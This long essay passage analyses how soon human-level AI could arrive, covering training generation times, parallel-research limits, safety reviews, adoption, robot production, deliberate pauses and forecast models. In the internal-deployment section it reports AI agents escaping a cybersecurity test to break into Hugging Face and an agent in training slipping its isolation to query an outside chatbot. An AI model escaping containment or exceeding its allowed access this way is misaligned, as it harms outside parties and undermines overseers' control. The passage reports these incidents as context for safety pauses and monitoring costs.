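A fixed generation time still allows progress to accelerate. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first four improve AI by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. After a year, AI is 2 × 4 × 8 × 16 = 1,024 times as good. The doubling time has fallen from three months to about three weeks, but each generation still takes three months, a limit that someone tracking only the doubling time would miss.

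Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get close to zero. In the possible explosion he describes, growth would speed up while AI shortened each generation from human to machine speed. Once generations could get no shorter, growth would settle at a high but steady percentage rate, provided each generation still improved AI by the same proportion. Growth would slow later as AI approached some limit on its ability.

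The mathematics is sound, but it is Ord's judgement that generation time has a lower limit, and he does not estimate the length of the shortest possible round. He also stresses that nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence, so "twice as good" has no clear meaning outside the model. Whether growth could ever become infinite matters little for a minimum-time estimate. If human-level AI is three rounds away and no round can take less than a month, it is at least three months away. Ord's result gives no reason to expect a longer wait, and he notes that even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of progress every year.

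### How many researchers can work at once

A company can't shorten a round indefinitely by adding researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Adding engineers, however many, could not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

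The standard growth model has no such limit. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, adds one with this rule:

effective research = the smaller of (available research effort, research effort that can work usefully in parallel)

Suppose a company runs 20 million automated researchers but can find separate, useful work for only 200,000. Doubling the total to 40 million would achieve nothing until it found better ways to divide and combine the work. The company would do better to use the chips for experiments or for fewer, more capable researchers.

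Trammell identifies two causes of the limit. The first is that training runs and experiments contain calculations that need the results of earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each experiment. The second is that researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and agree on what to try next.

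The limit can rise as coordination improves, and its effect on growth depends on how quickly it rises. The table assumes that r, the returns to research effort, is high enough that progress would accelerate if there were no limit.

| How quickly the limit rises | What happens to growth |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the research workforce | It accelerates as in the standard model |
| Faster than technology improves, but slower than the workforce grows | It accelerates more slowly |
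| Only fast enough to keep growth exponential | It may reach a higher rate, but does not keep accelerating |

Automation could raise the limit a great deal at the start. New copies of an AI need no training period and can share code, records of experiments and everything their predecessors learned. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would. Trammell expects developers to eventually make their AI researchers more varied than human ones.

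Trammell's rule is strict, since it gives no value to researchers above the limit, but it restricts only the gain from adding researchers. AI could still speed up progress by getting better at choosing which ideas to pursue. Trammell does not predict that the limit will delay an intelligence explosion, because hardly anyone has tried to measure it. Past data are little help, since he thinks research has usually had too few researchers rather than too many to coordinate. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing how much they achieve in a fixed time.

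### Which waits are firm and which are habits

An estimator can test each wait by asking whether it would remain if the company had more chips, had unlimited automated researchers and accepted a slightly less capable model. The calculations in a training run would still have to happen in sequence, because each adjustment to the model depends on the one before. A model would also still have to be at least partly trained before it could help with the next. New chip factories and data centres take years to build, regardless of progress in software.

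The length of today's training runs is mostly a choice that companies make because a longer run produces a better model and, at the present pace, a few months' delay does them fairly little harm. Retraining from scratch is also partly a choice, though nobody has shown how far a company could get without it. The tasks that people still do are a temporary limit, but nobody knows when it will end. The number of researchers who can usefully work at once is unknown.

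| Wait | Assumption for a fast case | Assumption for a slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that people still do | None after full automation | 10% of the work stays at the old pace, so the speed-up cannot exceed 10 |
| First training run after automation | 3 months | 7.5 months |
| Later runs | Each half as long as the last | No shorter than the first |
| Limit on parallel research | High enough not to matter | The pace jumps once and then stays constant |

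For three generations, the two sets of assumptions about training differ by about 17 months. Companies could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing how long their runs take, and Ord suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times. If runs already took only one month when automation arrived, the fast case would be much easier to believe.

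## Adding the time for testing, release and adoption

After a company trains a human-level AI, it still has to test the system, and people still have to put it to work. The company can use the AI in its own research, sell it to the public, or wait for it to spread until it does much of the economy's work. Each of these adds a different amount of time.

The feedback loop requires only that the developer use the model in its own research, because that is where a model helps to build its successor. Chan and colleagues point out that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. Public release affects the date of human-level AI only if the definition requires it, as LEAP's definition of AGI does. Adoption across the economy counts only if the definition depends on the work AI actually does.

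Release and adoption do matter indirectly, because revenue from customers funds chips and their use of AI produces the feedback that Reed considers essential outside AI research. But existing products already provide revenue and feedback, so a company can start using its newest model internally while it sells older ones.

### Use inside the developer's own research

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to wider use. During research, the model runs in isolated environments without internet access. After the first review, staff can use it in their daily work, and it can access the internet and the company's internal messages and source code.

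A model can do useful research before the internal review. During the research stage, for example, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. But an AI can't do a whole research job without access to the company's code or training systems, so full automation has to wait for the review unless the company builds an isolated copy of everything its researchers use.

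OpenAI's recent pauses give some idea of how long safety work can take. In July, its agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Separately, OpenAI found signs that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the top level of cyberattack ability in its safety policy. According to Fortune (2026), the company then paused parts of its AI development for the first time over safety concerns.

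| What OpenAI stopped or delayed | How long |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, before 18 August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |

The September pause began when an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the job about two and a half hours later. Finding the cause and adding new barriers took 11 days, so a faster alarm would have saved almost no time.

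BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced only on 23 October that it had resumed training its most advanced models. Counting from the start of the pause to the announcement would give 33 days instead of 11. The announcement also covered internal use, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. If some internal use resumed after 1 October, the feedback loop was delayed by more than 11 days.

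The two completed pauses add up to 25 days, or 14% of the second half of 2026. Progress probably slowed by less than this, since other research continued. However, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes many smaller stoppages as engineers moved research projects one by one to more secure systems. It says this work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

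Monitoring slows research even when nothing goes wrong. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored. If a company had a fixed number of chips for running and monitoring AI researchers, it could run only 1/1.2, or 83%, as many researchers as it could without monitoring. Under the formula Tadepalli used, with experiment compute unchanged, software progress would slow to 0.83^0.55, or 90%, of its former speed, so a year's work would take a little over 13 months.

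Reviews may also become a step in every generation of models. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In the fast case, where each run takes half as long as the last, three generations need 5.3 months of training in total. A separate two-week review for each generation would add 1.4 months, or about a quarter. Reviews would add a larger share as runs get shorter, because better algorithms don't speed up a review that depends on people's judgement.

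An estimator could allow two weeks per generation for a fast case, or nothing if testing overlaps with training, and two months for a slower case. Human-level AI may well need the longer allowance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches a Critical threshold, even if the company never plans to release it. More capable models are likely to reach more of these thresholds.

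### Public release

Astra is also an example of a delayed release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities and would slow development until it had suitable safeguards. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had confirmed the Critical rating and set out the safeguards for release. OpenAI published the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, the same month. The whole process therefore took less than eight weeks, and some of the testing would have happened anyway.

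So two months is a reasonable allowance for release under current company rules, and for a fast case we can assume that most of it overlaps with internal use. Approval by a government agency could take longer for reasons unrelated to the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the US Food and Drug Administration held its advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the agency had to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings, and faster research would not have shortened that period.

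### Adoption across the economy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and spreading those products through the economy. Methods can improve quickly while products take decades to spread, because people, organisations and laws have to change.

Electricity is their main historical example. Factories gained little at first from replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had rearranged their buildings around small motors and retrained their workers. Companies may similarly have to redesign jobs, records and lines of responsibility before AI makes much difference to their output.

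Safety concerns add to the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hospitals adopted after it did well in its developer's tests. In practice it missed two thirds of cases. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test each new system slowly in their own wards, however well it performs elsewhere.

They also warn against confusing the number of users with the amount of work AI does. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a later guide to their argument, they note that almost a year after reasoning models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day.

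Business surveys show the same slow start. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7% of firms were using AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023, and 9.7% in August 2025. When it asked about AI use in any business function, about 18% of firms said yes around the end of 2025. If adoption follows an S-shaped curve, the share using AI to produce goods or services would reach 50% in about 2029 and 90% in about 2033. Even then, a firm would count as a user if AI did only a little of its work.

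AI companies have moved much faster. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, a span of 16 months. Anthropic is an extreme case because it has expert staff, a strong motive to automate and a product that computers can test. But it shows that AI can quickly take over a large share of a job once it does the job well and nobody outside the company has to approve the change.

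Narayanan and Kapoor's historical argument applies better to tools that people must learn to use than to AI that can do a whole job. A new accountancy firm could start with AI staff and win customers from older firms without reorganising anything. A hospital or court would still have to settle who is legally responsible for mistakes, and customers might prefer to deal with a person. So their estimate that adoption will take decades is strongest for regulated work and for organisations with little competition.

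If human-level AI is defined by the work AI actually does, a reasonable fast estimate for unregulated office work is two years after release, somewhat longer than the change in coding took at Anthropic. A slower estimate should allow two decades or more. These figures are much less certain than the times for review and release, because no one has yet sold an AI that meets most definitions of human-level ability.

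### Physical work and the supply of robots

The "all tasks" and "all occupations" definitions include physical work, but a company could use a fairly small fleet of robots to show that its AI met them. Ten robots for each of 1,000 physical occupations would be 10,000 machines, and the research firm Omdia counted roughly 13,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2025. For these definitions, the robots' skill is therefore a much bigger obstacle than their number.

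The number of robots matters if robots have to do the work. Suppose a country has 60 million physical jobs and a robot can work 120 hours a week at a person's speed, as much as three people working 40 hours each. The country would need 20 million robots. About 4.7 million industrial robots were in use worldwide in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but most are fixed machines that repeat a few movements.

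The table starts with 13,000 suitable robots in 2025, assumes that they all go to this one country, and ignores breakdowns.

| Yearly growth in production | Year in which the total passes 20 million | Production in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2035 | 13 million |
| 3-fold | 2032 | 28 million |
| 5-fold | 2030 | 41 million |

Car factories show that output on this scale is possible, since the world makes about 90 million vehicles a year and each weighs about as much as 20 humanoid robots. But making a robot's gears, motors and hands requires different machinery, and suppliers would have to expand too. During the Second World War, Ford's Willow Run plant took about three years from the start of construction to reach a rate of one bomber an hour. Fivefold growth every year for five years would require an industrial mobilisation, and investors would be unlikely to pay for it until the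 robots worked well.

Someone whose definition of human-level AI requires robots to do most physical work could therefore add at least three years after capable robots exist. Better AI could help design the factories and plan the supply chains, but people would have to build the first factories. The wait would be shorter if companies had expanded production before the software was ready.

### Deliberate delay

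Pauses and reviews can also be part of a deliberate policy to slow AI down. Most minimum-time estimates assume nobody adopts such a policy. This assumption made sense when developers hardly discussed slowing down, but several events in 2026 could make it false.

Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed under a voluntary White House accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The accord also sets a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. Hiring an auditor does not stop any training, so these deadlines would delay human-level AI only if companies had to wait for an auditor's approval or fix what the auditor found before continuing to train.

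*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a plan to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but has not specified the threshold or the test. A limit that applied only above human level would not delay human-level AI. But AI already exceeds people at some tasks, so a limit on particular skills, such as AI research or hacking, could take effect sooner.

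Governments could make a slowdown harder to avoid. Chan and colleagues suggest that they consider limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and prepare ways to pause particular AI research projects in data centres. They also recommend developing tools to verify international agreements, because a country is unlikely to hold back if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. An agreement would take time to negotiate, so it is more likely to affect an estimate for 2029 than one for 2027, though a serious accident could shorten the negotiations.

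Companies also face strong pressure to move quickly. A company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to a rival. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's August pause because it thought its own safeguards made one unnecessary. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that both companies were also preparing to go public. This gives them a reason to show investors rapid growth. Governments that fear falling behind another country may also push companies to go faster.

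Competition also limits how much one company's pause can change the earliest date. If nobody else slows down,

delay to the earliest date = the smaller of (length of the leader's pause, leader's lead over the next company)

If the leading company is two months ahead of its rival and pauses for six months, the pause delays the earliest arrival of human-level AI by only two months, because the rival gets there first. The delay could be somewhat longer if the rival had been copying the leader's methods. If all the leading companies pause together, the delay may be the full six months.

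Even a joint pause may add less time than it lasts if it covers only large training runs. If researchers keep making algorithms three times as efficient each year during a six-month pause, the next run will need only 1/√3, or 58%, as much compute. A run that would have taken three months will then take 1.7, so the net delay is 4.7 months. More chips could shorten the run further. Pausing experiments as well would remove most of this saving.

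A cap on the pace of progress, by contrast, can cancel the speed-up from automation. The table below applies several policies to an invented schedule in which human-level AI takes 24 months at twice the old pace.

| Assumption about deliberate delay | Time to human-level AI |
|---|---|
| None | 24 months |
| A separate two-week review for each of three generations | 25.4 months |
| All leading companies stop all AI R&D for six months | 30 months |
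| All leading companies limit progress to the old pace | 48 months |

An estimator should first publish the minimum time assuming no deliberate delay, then at least one estimate that assumes a specific policy, stating who slows down, what they stop and for how long. "With some regulation" is too vague, since the policies in the table add anything from six weeks to two years. Both estimates should include the testing that companies already do. Otherwise the difference between them would include time that the policy didn't add.

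## Putting the steps together into a schedule

The schedule starts on 1 December 2026 and ends when a company finishes testing a TED-AI, an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The company must first reach SAR, the point at which it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team.

### One schedule in three versions

Every number in the table is an assumption. All three versions also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The "old pace" is the pace of progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

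| Assumption | Few obstacles | Some obstacles | Strong obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress still needed to reach SAR, in months at the old pace | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Pace until SAR, relative to the old pace | 3 times | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| Time to reach SAR | 8 months | 12 months | 37 months |
| Research from SAR to TED-AI | 14 months | 22.5 months | 45 months |
| Training that research has to wait for | 3 weeks | 3 months | 22.5 months |
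| Testing | 2 weeks | 2 months | 6 months |
| **Total** | **23 months** | **39.5 months** | **110 months** |
| **Finish** | **November 2028** | **March 2030** | **February 2036** |

The 24 months come from a forecast of 10 November by Lifland and colleagues, who extended the recent pace in a straight line and found that SAR would probably arrive by the end of 2027, about a year away. A year at twice the old pace brings 24 months of progress at the old pace. The strong version uses 48 months, in case research judgement is improving more slowly than other abilities. The three paces span the range METR considered plausible for Anthropic.

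All three versions assume that software quality has to double five times, a 32-fold improvement, to get from SAR to TED-AI. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, as in the growth model. With few obstacles, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^5) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 14 months

With some obstacles, each doubling takes as long as the first, so five take 22.5 months. With strong obstacles, each doubling takes twice that long because of data shortages.

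In the first two versions, the company trains intermediate models while research continues, so only the final training run adds time. With few obstacles, the three runs take 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months. With some obstacles, every run takes three months. In the strong version, the three runs take 7.5 months each, and research stops during them. Each model then waits two months for its safety review.

### The assumption that moves the total most

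The next table starts from the version with some obstacles and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Faster value | Slower value | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings from SAR to TED-AI (5) | 2: saves 13.5 months | 10: adds 22.5 months | 36 months |
| Delay from data (none) | – | Doublings take twice as long: adds 22.5 months | 22.5 months |
| Training that research waits for (3 months) | 3 weeks: saves 2 months | Three runs of 7.5 months: adds 19.5 months | 22 months |
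| Old-pace progress needed for SAR (24 months) | 12 months: saves 6 months | 48 months: adds 12 months | 18 months |
| Length of later doublings (same as the first) | Each 76% as long as the last: saves 8.5 months | Each 15% longer: adds 8 months | 16 months |
| Pace until SAR (2 times) | 3 times: saves 4 months | 1.3 times: adds 6.5 months | 10.5 months |
| Testing (2 months) | 2 weeks: saves 1.5 months | 6 months: adds 4 months | 5.5 months |

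The number of doublings between SAR and TED-AI affects the total most, but nobody has measured it, so the range of 2 to 10 is a guess. The pace until SAR has received far more attention since METR's report, but it changes the total by less than a third as much.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a related objection to the fastest forecasts. METR's evidence is about automating AI research. People who expect human-level AI to take a long time often accept that AI research could be automated soon, but think the step from SAR to TED-AI will be slow because AI companies lack data from other fields. METR's report gives them no reason to change that view.

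The number of doublings matters much less if progress accelerates. In the version with few obstacles, ten doublings would take 17.5 months instead of 14, because the later doublings are short.

That version also requires progress to become only three times as fast as at the start by the fifth doubling, which takes 1.5 months. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, still finds it plausible that a shortage of experiment compute will cap progress at several times today's pace. Such a cap would stop a runaway acceleration but would hardly delay this schedule.

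The schedule could be even shorter. If automation also tripled the pace on the first day, all five doublings would take 4.7 months. If there were few other obstacles, testing would then finish after about 14 months, in late January 2028.

### *AI 2027* against events

The best-known fast schedule is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. They wrote it one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and then asking what would come next. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on trends, war games and expert comments for each step. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, during 2027.

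The scenario was faster than a median forecast, but it was not a minimum. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, suggests treating it as roughly 80th-percentile fast, which means about a 20% chance that events would move at least that quickly.

One advantage of a detailed scenario is that people can check it as time passes. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They then stretched the scenario's timeline to match. Coding automation moved from 21 months after publication to 32 (21/0.65), or December 2027, and superintelligence moved from 33 months to 51, or mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, they moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

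The 65% is an average of very different results. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, while the best score on a standard coding benchmark had reached only 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%. By July 2026, more data had raised the main figure to about 75%, which would move coding automation to August 2027 and superintelligence to the end of 2028.

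In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR is right, AI's effect on the pace of research is five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario therefore looked too slow, although it had looked too fast by a different measure in July. Stretching a scenario gives a date quickly, but that date can move by a year or more depending on which measure the forecaster uses.

### The AI Futures Model up to August 2026

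AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the simpler forecasting model published with *AI 2027*. It covers progress from today's AI to superintelligence, including how compute, human researchers and AI contribute to that progress and how progress makes AI more useful for research. The group initially used METR's time horizon to estimate how capable an Automated Coder would have to be.

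The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one did, in large part because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. METR's findings at Anthropic have since made that estimate look too low.

In April 2026, the dates began to move earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, instead of every 5.5 as before. Kokotajlo had also thought that an Automated Coder needed a time horizon of three years at an 80% success rate, but he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

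In August, Lifland and colleagues added their method based on coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up software engineers. It assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so an uplift of 1, meaning no help at all, counts as zero. With Kokotajlo's twofold uplift at the time, 20-fold uplift for an Automated Coder and a doubling time of five months, the wait is

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

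This gives May 2028. The three forecasters then combined this method with others based on time horizons and revenue, and used their judgement to adjust the results. Their forecasts for an Automated Coder assume that development goes as fast as technology allows.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
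| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' 10% dates are five months apart, their medians are 26 months apart, and their 90% dates are 40 years apart, so they disagreed much less about the early end of the forecast than the late end. Because they work together and share a model, their agreement on the early dates is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters would be.

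### The update of 10 November

METR's report on Anthropic surprised Lifland and colleagues. They calculate that it implies AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November 2026. They expect SAR in 2027, a date they estimated in several ways, and now give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028.

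| Method | How it works | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent pace in a straight line until AI is good enough at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Extends the uplift that staff report as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extends the share of Anthropic's R&D tasks that AI does with little supervision | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Extends the growing gain in uplift from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
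| Davidson's simple model | Assumes that software progress alone can keep accelerating | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only simulated histories in which AI's speed-up is about 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Most of these dates fall in 2027, but the methods are not independent. Several rely on the same METR report, on Anthropic's benchmark scores or on what its staff say about their own productivity. If METR overestimated AI's contribution or Anthropic is unusual, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

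The filtered model simulates many histories with different values for the unknown quantities, then discards those that don't match METR's findings. The few that remain were unlikely under the original forecast, so the February date depends heavily on how the model behaves at unusual values. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the remaining histories had been accelerating less quickly. The forecasters published the update within days of METR's report and warned that it might contain errors.

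Uplift is an especially weak input. Tadepalli shows that even an uplift of 7 would be extreme, and the polls of Anthropic's staff gave 12. In the model he uses, an uplift of 7 means Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up the best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the typical researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to an uplift of about 1.3.

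If the doubling time is still five months, the August formula puts an Automated Coder four months away with an uplift of 12 today and 30 months away with an uplift of 1.3. The true uplift is probably between those two values. Staff tend to overestimate their own gains, but OpenAI's question compared two AI models, so it left out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The forecast of TED-AI before 2028 is harder to defend, because the second step would have to be very quick. If SAR arrived in July 2027, five doublings and a three-week training run would have to fit into less than six months. Even if each doubling took 76% as long as the one before, the first would have to take about 1.6 months instead of 4.5. This could happen if automation sped up research at once, or if TED-AI needed fewer doublings.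 But nobody has evidence for either, so 65% looks too high.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Four days before that update, Cotra concluded from METR's report that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She estimates a tenfold uplift, which she compares to a bubble where each researcher experiences ten days for every day outside. She expects the uplift to rise as AI improves, which would make further improvements come sooner.

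This argument depends mostly on the claim that progress compounds. If progress stays at twice the old pace, the next year brings two years' worth of old-pace progress. If the pace starts there and doubles every six months, the year brings 4.3 years' worth, and if it doubles every three months, 10.8 years' worth. METR measured the pace over roughly one year, which gives little evidence of how quickly the pace itself is rising. Mowshowitz also points out that with exponentials in general, small changes in the acceleration can shift the date a great deal.

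Cotra calls the tenfold uplift very uncertain, with substantially more or less being plausible. She did not take part in METR's study or see the unredacted report. She also points out that AI's uplift has to keep rising just to hold progress at twice the old pace, because easy ideas run out sooner while the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate. Compounding begins only if the uplift rises faster than that.

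Her extrapolation is best read as the earliest date, assuming the feedback is strong and nothing interrupts it. She does not present it as her median estimate.

### The error of adding best cases

Someone who builds a schedule from the fastest plausible time for each stage gets a total that is much less likely than any of its parts. Suppose that a project has five independent stages, each with a 10% chance of going as fast as its best case. All five do so with a probability of

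0.1^5 = 0.00001

or once in 100,000 cases.

This slightly exaggerates the problem, because the project could also meet the total if one stage beat its best case by enough to offset a delay in another. For example, suppose each stage takes between 0 and 10 months, with every duration equally likely. Each then has a 10% chance of taking a month or less. The chance that all five together take five months or less is 0.5^5/120, or about 1 in 3,800. That is much higher than 1 in 100,000 but still far below 10%.

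Adding worst cases produces the same error in the other direction. The schedule with strong obstacles combines slow progress, poor data, long training runs and long reviews, so its date of 2036 is less likely than any one of those problems.

But real stages are rarely independent. A better way for AI to learn would bring SAR closer, reduce the need for data and shorten the training runs. If a single cause determined whether all five stages went fast, the chance that they all did would be 1 in 10. The true chance is therefore between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10, and the estimator can't narrow it down without asking which causes the stages share.

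### The error of multiplying hurdles

The opposite error makes human-level AI look almost impossible. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists ten things that must all happen by 2043 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Event by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
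| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not cause a fatal delay | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% |
| Wars do not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |

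The product is 0.4%. It is this low in large part because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and that companies have already deployed at scale. TED-AI doesn't require robots, a cost limit or mass deployment. Without the rows for running costs, robots and mass production, their remaining numbers multiply to 9%.

Multiplying the probabilities does not require the events to be independent. If each figure really does assume that the earlier events have happened, the product is correct. The difficulty is in making that assumption fully. Suppose that human-level AI faces ten hurdles and that we live either in an easy world, where each hurdle has a 90% chance of falling, or in a hard one, where each has a 10% chance. If both worlds are equally likely, each hurdle taken alone has a 50% chance. Multiplying ten of these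 gives 0.1%. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9^10 + 0.5 × 0.1^10 = 17%

Clearing the first hurdle is strong evidence for the easy world, so the chance of clearing the second should rise from 50% to 82%. A forecaster who keeps assigning about 50% to each hurdle is not accounting for the evidence from earlier successes.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders adjust for this danger. They assume that a world close to success would build factories and power stations much faster than today, and they raise their estimates of the risk of war and regulation because other countries and workers would feel threatened. It is least clear that they adjust enough in their estimate for the cost of running the AI, which is their lowest.

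They estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least a thousand times the next-highest estimate, 10^17. Current prices are also a useful check. At $15 per million tokens, the 500,000 tokens that Chan and colleagues count as a researcher's working day cost $7.50, or less than a dollar an hour. Today's models can't do the whole job, but human-level AI could use 25 times as many tokens and still cost less than $25 an hour. Raising this probability alone from 16% to 80% increases the product from 0.4% to 2%.

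Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also deny that they have left out other routes, since their steps do not depend on any particular algorithm. But some of the steps are unnecessary if others happen early. If researchers found the algorithms in 2030, an AI that learned no faster than a person would still have 13 years to learn a profession before 2043. A war in 2038 could not prevent an AI that was already working in 2035. Giving each event a single probability leaves out these effects of timing.

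A second route can also raise the total probability considerably. If present methods had a 10% chance of succeeding by some date and an unrelated brain-like method also had 10%, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

### Simulating whole paths

Both errors come from treating each stage separately and combining the results only at the end. A simulation like the one GAO ran for the medical centre can avoid them by building one complete history at a time. For each history, it first picks the conditions that affect several stages, such as how efficiently AI learns, and then durations that fit those conditions. If there are two routes, it uses whichever finishes first. A war or a pause adds months to the history instead of counting as a failure.

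The schedule above is small enough to show the effect by hand. It has three stages, which are reaching SAR, getting from SAR to TED-AI (including training), and testing. Suppose each stage has a 20% chance of taking as long as it does in the version with few obstacles, a 50% chance of taking as long as in the one with some obstacles, and a 30% chance of taking as long as in the one with strong obstacles. These probabilities are invented. There are 27 possible combinations, and the results depend on how often a common cause gives all three stages the same level of obstacles.

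| How the stages are linked | Chance of finishing by November 2028 | 10th percentile | Median | Chance of taking until February 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never linked | 0.8% | April 2029 | April 2031 | 3% |
| Linked in half of the histories | 10% | November 2028 | March 2030 | 16% |
| Always linked | 20% | November 2028 | March 2030 | 30% |

The durations and their probabilities are the same in every row. Linking the stages half the time makes the fastest schedule 13 times as likely, which moves it from a very rare outcome to the 10th percentile. It also makes the slowest schedule about six times as likely, because obstacles occur together too.

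Forethought simulated what happens after AI research is automated, giving each uncertain quantity a wide range and drawing values from those ranges many times. In about 60% of the runs, at least three years of progress happened in one year, and in about 20% at least ten years did. This spread of results is more informative than a single schedule, but it depends on the ranges the researchers chose.

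A simulation can repeat the old mistakes if it draws every quantity independently. The November update of the AI Futures Model partly corrects this by filtering out simulated histories that don't match what METR observed. If only fast histories match, the remaining values are ones that together produce fast progress. An estimator who can't measure how strongly the stages are linked can at least run the simulation with weak and strong links and publish both results.

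## Weighing a minimum against typical forecasts

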